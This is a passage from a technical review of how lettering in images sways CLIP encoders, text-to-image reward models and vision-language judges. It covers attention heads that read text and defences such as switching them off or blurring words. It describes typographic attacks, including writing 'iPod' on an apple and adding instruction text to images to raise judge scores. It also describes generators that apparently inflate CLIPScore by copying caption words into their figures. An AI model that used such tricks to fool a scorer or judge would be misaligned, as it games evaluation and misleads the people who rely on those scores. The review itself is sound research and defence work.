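Longer words scored higher than short ones, and rare words slightly higher than common ones. These results overlap because rare words tend to be longer. The researchers suggest that the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the text encoder, makes long words more distinctive. The training loss may also contribute, because reading "Wheelstand" on a poster rules out nearly every other caption in the batch, while reading "for" rules out few. If the pattern carries over to generated images, displaying "hippopotamus"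 would raise a score more than displaying "cat".

The researchers also drew two-word phrases, for which the score gradually fell as the text became very long. They take this as a sign that CLIP matches text word by word instead of treating a phrase as a unit. But longer phrases have to fit into the same 224 pixels, so their smaller letters might also explain the decline.

The removal test is another hint that CLIP matches displayed text to the caption word by word. Most pictures scored higher with only the caption's words painted out than with all their text painted out. The researchers compare this to a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order. They also give simpler explanations, namely that removing all text covers more of the picture and that their matching procedure missed some of the caption's words. A direct test would compare the scores for the lettering "dog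 bites man" and "man bites dog" with the same caption. If CLIP does match word by word, a picture could score higher by displaying a single word of a long prompt.

The test on blank backgrounds has no comparison with wrong words. Its images also contain no objects, so it doesn't show whether lettering would still affect the score next to a clearly visible object.

### A wrong word next to an object

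*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how encoders respond when the text in a picture contradicts the object shown. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 pictures show 660 different objects and 206 different words. The researchers made a clean version of each picture by covering the handwriting with the colour of the note, and a third version by adding the same word back in a printed font. The three versions therefore differ almost only in the lettering.

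For each picture, they computed one cosine with the name of the object and one with the written word, averaging each text vector over a set of phrasings such as "a photo of a clock". An encoder was correct if the object's name had the higher cosine. Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and printed words by 36. These are some of the results:

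| Encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 99.2% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The ViT-H/14 row matters most for reward models, because HPSv2 started from this encoder and PickScore probably did too. The encoder was almost always right when the note was blank, but when a wrong word was printed on it, the encoder scored that word higher than the visible object in slightly more than half of the pictures.

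Among encoders that did well on the clean pictures, the handwritten and printed versions of a word had the same effect about 85% of the time, meaning that either both overrode what the picture showed or neither did. In most of the remaining cases, only the printed word did. Lettering in generated images can look handwritten or printed, but clean print seems to have the stronger effect.

The lettering fooled OpenAI's CLIP more often than it fooled OpenCLIP at both sizes where the table allows a comparison. The order was the opposite on blank backgrounds, where OpenCLIP had the higher cosine. Both results can be right, because only the lettering contributes to the score on a blank background, while here it competes with an object. OpenCLIP may respond more strongly to words and even more strongly to objects, in which case the object would outweigh the lettering more often. Handwriting does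 not explain the reversal, since the order is the same with printed words. Neither test alone is enough to rank encoders by how much they would favour displayed prompt words.

Westerhoff and colleagues also compared encoders with the same design but different training data. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered pool of image-text pairs from the web was right on 88.7% of the pictures with handwritten words. Accuracy was 71.2% after training on only the pairs from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP had scored highly, and 79.2% with a LAION-style filter. The result for the CLIP-score filter supports the suspicion that filtering with CLIP passes on its sensitivity to written words. With a larger pool and a ViT-L/14, the CLIP-score filter lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 57.6%, but the LAION-style filter made no difference. All six encoders were right on at least 97% of the clean pictures.

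The size of the encoder had no clear effect, but encoders that divide the picture into smaller patches tended to match it to the wrong word more often, possibly because they preserve more detail in the letters. Errors also became more common as the note covered more of the picture. In LAION-2B, however, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* found that larger lettering did not usually go with a higher CLIP score, and that small lettering could also largely determine the score. Web images with large and small lettering differ in many other ways, such as their subjects and the length of their captions, so the sticky-note results are probably better evidence of the effect of size.

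Vision-language models, which some newer scorers use instead of CLIP, vary widely in how much a written word misleads them. Westerhoff and colleagues showed them each picture and asked them to choose between the object and the written word. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right on 99.5% of the clean pictures and 96.8% of those with a handwritten word. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 98.9% to 58.0%, while the 34-billion-parameter version scored 84.9% on the pictures with a handwritten word.

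Both LLaVA models use an OpenAI image encoder that was right only 33.9% of the time when classifying by cosine similarity. Its features apparently still contain enough information for a strong language model to identify the object. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question barely helped.

### How a prompt word differs from a misleading word

The sticky-note test compares two captions for the same picture, whereas a reward model scores different pictures for the same prompt. For the prompt "taxi", the clock with "taxi" beside it is like the bare windowsill with CAT painted on the wall, because the picture shows the word but not the object. If a model ranks the caption "taxi" above "clock" for this picture, the letters probably raised the score for "taxi". But the test records only which caption ranks first, and "taxi" could also rank first because the note lowered the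 score for "clock".

In image generation, the picture more often already shows the object and also displays its name. The simplified model of CLIP from earlier, in which the image vector is the sum of an object part $a$ and a lettering part $b$, rescaled to length 1, helps to separate the two effects. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The caption "clock" has a cosine of 0.25 with the part for a visible clock and 0.35 with the part for the written word "clock". The caption "taxi" also has a cosine of 0.35 with the part for the written word "taxi", and all unrelated pairs have a cosine of zero.

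With no lettering, the clock scores 0.25 for the caption "clock". Adding the word "taxi" changes the two scores to

$$s(\text{clock}) = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.18, \qquad s(\text{taxi}) = \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.25,$$

so the wrong word wins. If the note has the word "clock" on it instead, the score for "clock" becomes

$$s(\text{clock}) = \frac{0.25 + 0.35}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.42.$$

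In this example, a wrong word lowers the score for the correct caption by 0.07, and the right word raises it by 0.17. The size of the gain depends on assuming that the object and its written name contribute in different directions. If they pointed in the same direction, the word would add nothing, because the sum is scaled to length 1. The sticky-note results show that lettering can outweigh an object, but they don't measure how much a prompt word adds to a picture that already fits the prompt. Measuring that requires writing the word on such pictures and scoring them again.

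### Scrambling the letters in generated figures

In *TIKZERO*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) edited the lettering in generated images. Their generators turn a scientific figure's caption into a program in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in LaTeX documents. Labels such as "Encoder" are common in these figures, so a system can raise its CLIPScore by copying words from the caption into the drawing. Belouadi and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of CLIPScore on text-heavy images, citing the paper on their earlier generator, AutomaTikZ.

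To measure it, they applied the ROT13 cipher to all visible text and scored the figures again. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "Encoder" becomes "Rapbqre". The shapes, arrows and number of letters in each label stay the same. The image features for this score came from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss.

The researchers expected the amount of copying to depend on how a system receives the caption. AutomaTikZ v2 is a language model that takes the caption's words as input and writes the program directly. TikZero first converts the caption into predicted image features, and the part that writes the program receives only those features. The researchers trained two versions of it, one with a cosine loss and one with mean squared error. They also fine-tuned the cosine version in several ways, the best of which they call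 TikZero+. This table gives the scores times 100:

| System | Original text | Scrambled text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (from a language model) | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero, fine-tuned with caption words as extra input | 15.7 | 8.7 | 55.6% |
| IDEFICS 3 (8B) | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
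| TikZero, fine-tuned without them | 10.7 | 6.5 | 60.9% |
| TikZero (squared error) | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero (cosine) | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| AutomaTikZ (13B) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 (from a vision-language model) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 36.6% |

Most systems that receive the caption's words kept between a third and a half of their score, while the basic TikZero models kept more than 70%. The original AutomaTikZ also receives the words and kept 75%, but its initial score was so low that this percentage means little.

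Scrambling the letters changed part of the ranking. AutomaTikZ v2 had led the two basic TikZero models by more than five points. After the scrambling, it was slightly behind the squared-error version and less than a point ahead of the cosine version. IDEFICS 3, a general-purpose chatbot, fell from sixth place to ninth. The top three stayed in the same order, though GPT-4o's lead over TikZero+ shrank from 7.6 points to 1.8.

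The two fine-tuned TikZero models in the middle of the table are more closely matched, differing mainly in whether the program writer also receives the caption's words. Receiving them raised the score by 5.0 points when the images kept their original text, but by only 2.2 points when that text was scrambled. Slightly more than half of the improvement therefore depended on legible wording, and the rest presumably came from better drawings.

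A large drop does not prove that a system inflated its score with unnecessary text. Figures drawn by people kept only 50.8% of their score, since a good diagram often has to include words from its caption. Some of the loss could also be a penalty for the gibberish that the cipher puts in place of correct labels. The figures drawn by people are the fairest benchmark, and GPT-4o's figures kept about nine percentage points less of their score. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may inflate its score by copying too much of the caption.

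Human judges nevertheless judged GPT-4o's figures the best match for the captions. For each of 100 captions, Belouadi and colleagues showed annotators figures from four systems and asked which fitted the caption best and which fitted it worst. The share of "best" choices minus the share of "worst" choices was 0.40 for GPT-4o, 0.03 for TikZero+, −0.18 for AutomaTikZ v2 and −0.25 for the cosine version of TikZero. Ranking the four systems by CLIPScore gives the same order, both before and after scrambling.

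The gap between AutomaTikZ v2 and TikZero was smaller in the human evaluation than in CLIPScore, by 40% on the researchers' estimate, although the two scales are hard to compare. SigLIP was also less affected than CLIP by the sticky notes in the earlier test, so the same figures might have lost even more of their score with CLIP.

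## Where reading happens inside the CLIP image encoder

Changing the letters in a picture changes CLIP's score, and researchers have traced part of this effect to particular components of the image encoder. In OpenCLIP models, a few dozen attention heads carry much of the information about written words. Switching them off makes a model much less sensitive to misleading text and barely affects its recognition of ordinary objects. But reading and object recognition are not fully separate, because some units near the end of the network respond both to an object and to its written name.

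### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in the image encoders of OpenAI's CLIP models. Each neuron outputs a single number that depends on the picture. They looked for the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, and also drew English words as images to see which words activated it.

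One neuron in CLIP's image encoder responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A face neuron in an older vision model, Inception v1, did not respond significantly to drawings or text. A high output from the Spider-Man neuron could therefore mean that the picture contains the character or only the word, although other neurons in the encoder may distinguish the two.

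*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also describes neurons that respond mainly to spelling. One detects "-ing", and its output generally falls as more letter changes are needed to turn the text into that string. The researchers suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent words it can't fully read.

These findings led to the first typographic attacks. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested testing whether written words could mislead it. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. If CLIP computed these probabilities from cosines with the multiplier at its cap of 100, the cosine for "iPod" was only about 0.06 higher than the cosine for "meerkat". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes the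 best-known example, an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod.

Text in an image can also affect how well CLIP matches the image to a caption without repeating the caption's words. OpenAI reported that a finance neuron in CLIP responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and that activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. A generated image might therefore score higher if it displays words related to the prompt, so counting only exact prompt words could miss some of the effect.

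### Removing written content from the image vector

If written words occupy their own directions in CLIP's image vector, a linear operation can remove them. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned an orthogonal projection that separates written words from visual concepts. This projection deletes the part of a vector along chosen directions and leaves the rest.

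In the earlier example of a clock with the word "clock" beside it, the object and the lettering contributed perpendicular parts $a$ and $b$, and the score was 0.42. Projecting out $b$ and rescaling the vector returns the score to 0.25, its value without lettering. If the two parts were not perpendicular, the projection would also remove some of $a$.

Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, remove the content of a particular text description instead. Their main aim is to measure how varied a generator's images are apart from the variety in its prompts. For an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$, they compute

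$$u' = u - \Gamma v, \qquad \Gamma = C_{IT}\,C_{TT}^{-1}.$$

Here $C_{IT}$ is the covariance between image and text vectors across a dataset, and $C_{TT}$ is the covariance of the text vectors. $\Gamma$ gives the linear prediction of image vectors from text vectors with the least squared error. Subtracting this prediction from an image vector leaves the part that the text does not linearly predict.

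To test this on lettering, the researchers took pictures from ten ImageNet categories and wrote a random category name on each. When they clustered the original CLIP vectors, the groups followed the written names. After they subtracted the predictions made from descriptions such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image", the groups followed the depicted objects. They illustrate the change with example pictures from the clusters, so it is hard to tell how complete the removal was.

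The method requires specifying which word to remove, though OCR software could supply it. The same operation also removes objects. Ospanov and colleagues used it to cancel the pumpkin in a generated picture of a pumpkin next to an ostrich. For a picture of a cat with "cat" written underneath, removing the written word might also remove part of the cat. Their lettering test doesn't show whether this happens, because it used randomly chosen names.

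### Tracing text to attention heads

The vision transformers in OpenCLIP compute a vector for each patch of a picture and an extra vector, the class token, which gathers a summary of the picture and eventually becomes the image vector. In each layer, several attention heads pass information between these vectors. A head's attention weights determine how much the class token takes from each patch and how much from itself.

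In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first investigated where in the network the class token acquires information about lettering. They wrote a wrong category name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories. They then trained two linear classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written name.

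The object classifier's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The written-name classifier's accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the end in all five models. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both classifiers, while the layers between them tended to lower it, so the researchers looked for the source of the text information among the attention heads.

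They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had little text of their own. For each head, they measured the share of the class token's attention to patches that went to the lettering:

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text patches}} A_t}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{all patches}} A_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the attention weight on patch $t$. The text covered the lowest two rows of patches. Since ViT-H/14 has 16 rows, a head with no preference would score about one eighth. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. Only after these layers did the classifier for written names improve sharply.

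A head can attend to lettering without passing on the words, so Hufe and colleagues tested the effect of switching heads off. They started with the highest-scoring head and set its contribution to the class token to zero, leaving the patch vectors alone. If this improved object recognition on the lettered pictures, they kept the head off; otherwise they skipped it. They then tried the next head, stopping after ten skips in a row or when switching off another head would have lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to one percentage point below the original model's.

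Switching off the 24 attention heads that the search selected in ViT-H/14 raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with added text from 54.1% to 75.3%, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary pictures only from 83.7% to 83.4%. Across the five models, accuracy on pictures with added text rose by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually fell by less than one point, although ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a test of aircraft types.

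The researchers also varied how much of the chosen heads' attention they redirected from the patches to the class token itself. The more they redirected, the less the written names misled the model. Together with the switching-off results, this is good evidence that the heads carry text information to the class token and do not merely attend to the places where text appears.

Switching off these heads also makes CLIP worse at reading. When ViT-B had to identify single words in cropped photographs from a short list of possible answers, its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. ViT-H/14's accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 51.3%, so other parts of the larger encoder must still carry much of the information about words.

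Blurring the text in the picture worked even better against misleading names. Hufe and colleagues used OCR software to find the lettering and blurred it before passing the picture to CLIP. ViT-H/14 then recognised 80.0% of the objects in the lettered pictures, compared with 75.3% when the heads were off. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points in any of the five models. But the OCR software has to process every picture, whereas the search for heads runs only once per model.

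### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of heads by examining what their outputs represent. They trained a sparse dictionary on attention heads in the last fifth of the layers. The dictionary approximates each attention layer's output using a few features from a large learned set, and each feature belongs to one head.

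For each feature $c$, the researchers collected the $N$ pictures that activated it most strongly and computed how similar their CLIP vectors were:

$$\text{Clarity}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j.$$

A feature has high clarity when the pictures that activate it look alike, as they do for a feature that responds to Siamese cats. A feature for lettering may respond to product labels, book covers and watermarks, which otherwise have little in common, so its clarity is low. Liu and colleagues averaged the clarity of each head's features and selected the heads whose average was more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

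Clarity predicts a head's effect less reliably when the same few words appear in many of the pictures. When Liu and colleagues added words from a set of five to the pictures, the rank correlation between a head's clarity and its measured effect fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Pictures with the same word had similar CLIP vectors, so features that responded to lettering no longer had low clarity.

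In a second method for selecting heads, the researchers added text to the edges of pictures and used gradients to estimate how much each feature depended on the patches with text. Setting the cutoff for this method required some pictures with added text. In the late layers, heads with low clarity also tended to have features that depended on text.

Liu and colleagues switched off the selected heads by redirecting all of the class token's attention from the patches to itself. They also tried a gated version, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. The table gives object-recognition accuracy for ViT-H/14, with heads selected by clarity in the last two columns. All the test sets except the first contain misleading words.

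| Test set | No change | Dyslexify | Selected heads off | Gated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary pictures | 83.8% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| RTA-100, mixed typographic attacks | 53.4% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
| Disentangling, objects with sticky notes | 39.4% | 53.9% | 86.2% | 77.5% |
| PAINT, objects with sticky notes | 50.9% | 68.9% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D, generated signs and other text | 56.6% | 70.3% | 79.9% | 77.6% |

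The largest gain in the study was 46.9 percentage points, on Disentangling, but that set has only 171 pictures, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 to 54 points. The gain was 23.3 points on ImageNet-100-Text-D, which has 5,000 pictures. Those pictures are also closer to what reward models score, because an image-editing model added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other lettering to them.

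The advantage over Dyslexify is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify themselves and got 53.9% for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, but Hufe and colleagues had reported 72.2%. Hufe and colleagues' total number of heads for ViT-H/14 also implies 12 per layer, while Liu and colleagues count 16. If the earlier search covered only 12 per layer, it may have missed some of the heads that read text.

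Selecting heads by clarity lowered scores on ordinary pictures by an average of 1.0 point across five OpenCLIP models. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points, more than the maximum of 1% stated in the paper's abstract. Gating reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points, but the gains on the photographed attacks were also smaller.

As a control, Liu and colleagues switched off random late-layer heads in twenty trials per model, matching the number they had selected by clarity. For ViT-H/14, accuracy on lettered pictures rose by 7.9 points on average and 16.5 points at best, while ordinary accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average. Switching off the selected heads gave better results on both measures, so the choice of heads matters. But switching off random heads also helped this model somewhat, so not all of the 23.3-point gain is evidence of a specialised reading mechanism.

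The heads apparently respond to the appearance of writing even when it spells nothing. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the gradient method ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14. Many features within the heads can still distinguish words. The researchers tested 100 different words and found that, for 49% to 78% of the text features in ViT-H/14's last six layers, at least half of the ten most strongly activating pictures showed the same word.

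*Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (Joseph et al., 2025) takes a related approach. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which also breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and changes CLIP's behaviour by adjusting these features instead of switching off whole heads. According to Liu and colleagues, its recognition results were comparable to those of Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to CLIP's text input to counter misleading words. They did not compare Joseph et al.'s method directly with their own because its code was not available.

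### Switching off reading in a reward model

A developer could repeat either search on PickScore or HPSv2 and switch off the heads it finds, which would take much less compute than pretraining a new CLIP model without lettered images. Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested these scorers.

The closest evidence comes from WhyLesionCLIP, an OpenCLIP ViT-L model adapted to classify skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%. Hufe and colleagues repeated their search using skin-lesion pictures and raised accuracy to 81.4% on the pictures with misleading text and 84.4% on those without it. The approach can therefore work on a fine-tuned model, but the heads in HPSv2 may differ from those in the original ViT-H/14 because preference training updated the second half of the network.

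These classification tests also do not show how suppression would affect a reward model's scores. If an unrequested prompt word had been raising the score, suppression should move the difference $s(p, x_w) - s(p, x)$ towards zero. It should change the ranking of pictures without text very little. An encoder could pass the ImageNet test and still change that ranking substantially, because very small differences in cosine can decide a scorer's ranking and users' choices also depend on style and composition.

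Suppressing the heads would also reduce the credit an image gets for correctly showing requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign reading OPEN, a scorer that reads less well would be less able to distinguish it from a sign reading CLOSED. The gated version has the same problem, because it responds to the picture and not to the prompt. A developer could leave the heads on for prompts that ask for writing, but would also have to recognise prompts that only imply it, such as "a can of Coca-Cola". A separate OCR reward could check requested wording, as in Liang and colleagues' training experiments.

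The head interventions are less promising for reward models built on vision-language models, many of which use the patch vectors as well as the class token. Suppressing a head's contribution to only the class token leaves text information in the patches. Liu and colleagues therefore set the whole output of selected heads to zero in three families of vision-language models. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text improved by only about one point for Gemma 3 and did not improve significantly for InternVL3.5. For Gemma 3, zeroing random heads worked about as well as zeroing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions.

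Blurring can be more selective than either method of suppressing heads, and it works with any scorer. The developer could transcribe the lettering with OCR software and blur only words that the prompt doesn't call for. The software would need to recognise requested words even when they are misspelled. Otherwise, the developer might blur a sign reading OPNE when the prompt asked for OPEN, which would hide the mistake from the scorer.

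## Whether preference-trained reward models keep the bonus for displayed prompt words

No published experiment appears to have added, removed or swapped prompt words in an image and reported how its score changed under PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward or VQAScore. The same is true of MPS, which learns from human judgements of several separate aspects of an image. An appendix may contain a small test, but for now any answer for these scorers has to be inferred from how they work and their training data. There is a direct measurement for general-purpose vision-language judges.

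### Prompt words and vision-language judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight vision-language models to score how well 500 images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 matched their instructions. The researchers changed details of many instructions before generating the images, so an image scored against a request for three flamingos in a meadow might show four in a rainforest. Many of the images therefore deserved a low score.

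They then wrote text on the images. One version had a keyword from the instruction, such as "Cat", and another had the whole instruction. A third had the phrase "Reference Image", which is a rough control because it doesn't come from the instruction. The table gives average scores for five of the judges, calculated from the paper's results for people, animals, illustrations and indoor scenes.

| Judge | No added text | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Whole instruction |
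|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 2.36 | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 0.96 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.70 |

The whole instruction raised the average score for every judge in the table and every kind of image, including outdoor scenes. The keyword raised it in 19 of 20 cases, though often only slightly. For four of the five judges, the keyword also raised the score more than "Reference Image" did, so the match with the instruction probably mattered. The fifth, LLaVA-1.5, gave slightly higher scores for "Reference Image".

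The control is imperfect because the researchers chose "Reference Image" to suggest that the image was authentic. Edits without words could also raise scores. A black border increased GPT-4.1-mini's average from 1.36 to 1.50, more than either the keyword or the whole instruction did. The study had no blank patch or scrambled word to separate the effect of the words from that of altering the image.

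Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes reduced the keyword's effect only from 6.6% to 6.2%. These judges are all large models prompted to give a score, so the results don't carry over directly to PickScore or HPSv2.

### Why the bonus might survive preference training

PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned from CLIP encoders, which often match a picture to a word written in it instead of the object it shows. Fine-tuning on human preferences can correct this directly only if the paired training images differ in the text they display and people's choices depend on that difference.

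Suppose two pictures are equally good, but only one displays a prompt word, and the scorer gives that picture a bonus of $d$ after multiplying by the temperature factor. If a share $q$ of people prefer the picture with the word, the average training loss and its derivative are

$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - q.$$

Training lowers the bonus when the predicted preference $\sigma(d)$ is above the real share $q$, and raises it when the prediction is too low.

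The effect of this correction depends on how many pairs contain one picture that displays a prompt word and one that doesn't. PickScore and HPSv2 were each trained on roughly half a million comparisons. If 1% of those were such pairs, there would be about 5,000, or slightly more than one per training step. The real share is unknown. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference training leaves a scorer largely insensitive to properties that rarely affect people's votes.

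As an illustration of how much a surviving bonus could matter, take the drop of about 0.035 in CLIP's score when researchers painted caption words out of web images. If PickScore gave a bonus of the same size and its temperature factor were 100, the score difference would be 3.5. The predicted preference would then be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.5}} \approx 0.97.$$

PickScore would predict that 97% of people prefer the picture with the word, even if the two were otherwise identical.

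This does not estimate how PickScore behaves, because the 0.035 comes from OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 model before any preference training. It is also the average change from removing words from web images, many of which show posters and products named in the caption. Adding the word "cat" to a generated picture that already shows a cat could have a much smaller effect, or a negative one if the word hides something. Fine-tuning also changes the vectors and can change the temperature factor.

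The size of the bonus in this example is itself a reason to doubt that it would survive preference training. If people were indifferent to the word, the average loss on such pairs would be 1.78, compared with 0.69 without the bonus. The derivative would be 0.47, close to the largest value possible when $q$ is one half, so training would push strongly against the bonus wherever suitable pairs occurred. Training would correct a bonus of 0.002 in cosine much less strongly, since it changes the predicted preference only from 50% to 55%, but a bonus of that size could still affect which of a hundred images gets the highest score.

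Fine-tuning can also change how a scorer reads text in images even when no training pairs differ in lettering, because the same weights process everything in the image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scorers preferred a correct description of an image to an incorrect one. HPSv3 was right 76.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it was trained from. HPSv3 agreed with human preferences more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, at 66.8% compared with 56.6%.

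When Su and colleagues trained a smaller vision-language model on ImageReward's data, it lost much of its visual understanding even when they updated only the last four layers. Early checkpoints were worse than later ones. They did not test whether the model could still read text in images, but their results weaken the assumption that an ability survives just because the preference data contain nothing about it. A reward model that became worse at reading would probably give a smaller bonus for displayed prompt words. If it instead became worse at recognising objects, those words could count for more in its score.

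### Why preference training might remove it

People may dislike stray lettering, especially if it looks like a watermark or a misspelled caption. If they regularly reject pictures that contain it, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score those pictures lower.

Scorers do learn other preferences from their training data. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), people tend to rate images with more attractive faces higher even when the images are no more faithful to the prompt, and preference models learn this bias. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives another likely example. Pick-a-Pic contains many sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts, and generators fine-tuned with PickScore produced more unsafe images than those fine-tuned with HPSv2, even for harmless prompts.

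But preference training doesn't reliably make a scorer penalise every visible flaw. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which only one picture had an obvious artifact, such as a distorted object. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, just over half. ImageReward did so in 133 and tied in seven. The artifacts were mostly errors of shape, so a scorer could be better or worse at detecting unwanted letters. Ban and colleagues observed that some reward models encourage generators to add garbled text nobody asked for.

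A scorer could also learn to penalise all writing in images, but penalise prompt words less than other words. Training against this scorer would not encourage a generator that never writes to start. But if a generator already puts words on many of its images, the training would still favour prompt words over other words.

### Lettering in the preference data

The strength of both arguments depends on what the training pictures look like and how people chose between them. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes how these choices were collected for Pick-a-Pic and for HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, summarise the instructions for HPDv2 and ImageReward, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) covers HPSv3's data. Ban and colleagues trained a newer scorer on votes from Arena, a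 website where people compare generators without knowing which made each picture.

| Scorer | Training data | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Over 500,000 choices by users of a web application | Which picture they preferred |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 choices among 434,000 images | Match with the prompt and image quality, with quality taking precedence |
| ImageReward | About 137,000 comparisons by annotators | Match, fidelity and harmlessness, followed by an overall ranking |
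| HPSv3 | About 1 million choices | Aesthetics and match with the prompt |
| Arena reward model | About 5 million votes | Which picture they preferred |

None of these descriptions lists lettering as a separate criterion. An HPDv2 annotator could reject a picture with an unwanted word for its image quality or its match with the prompt, or could accept the word as harmless. Because of the rule that quality comes first, annotators might prefer an attractive picture with a misspelled sign to a plainer one with the right wording. Pick-a-Pic users judged pictures for their own prompts and were free to care about lettering or ignore it.

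There seems to be no published count of how many prompts in these datasets ask for text. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 34.9% of the entries in Pick-a-Pic but only 4.7% of its distinct prompts. A few popular prompts could therefore have a large influence on a reward model, whether they ask for text or never lead to any.

The generators matter as much as the prompts, because they probably garbled most of the lettering in the datasets' pictures. ImageReward's pictures come from Stable Diffusion, and HPDv2's come from ten generators. Both datasets date from 2023, as does Pick-a-Pic. Even Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later model, had a text score near zero before Liang and colleagues trained it with an OCR-based reward.

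PickScore and HPSv2 may have learned from many pictures with malformed letters and very few with a clean, correctly spelled prompt word that nobody requested. If they learned to penalise writing in general, they might also penalise the clean word. But people may reject garbled letters because they are malformed, and learning to penalise malformed shapes would not lead a scorer to penalise a neat "CAT" in the corner. Newer generators can produce that neat word, so their images may reveal a bonus that the older training pictures rarely showed.

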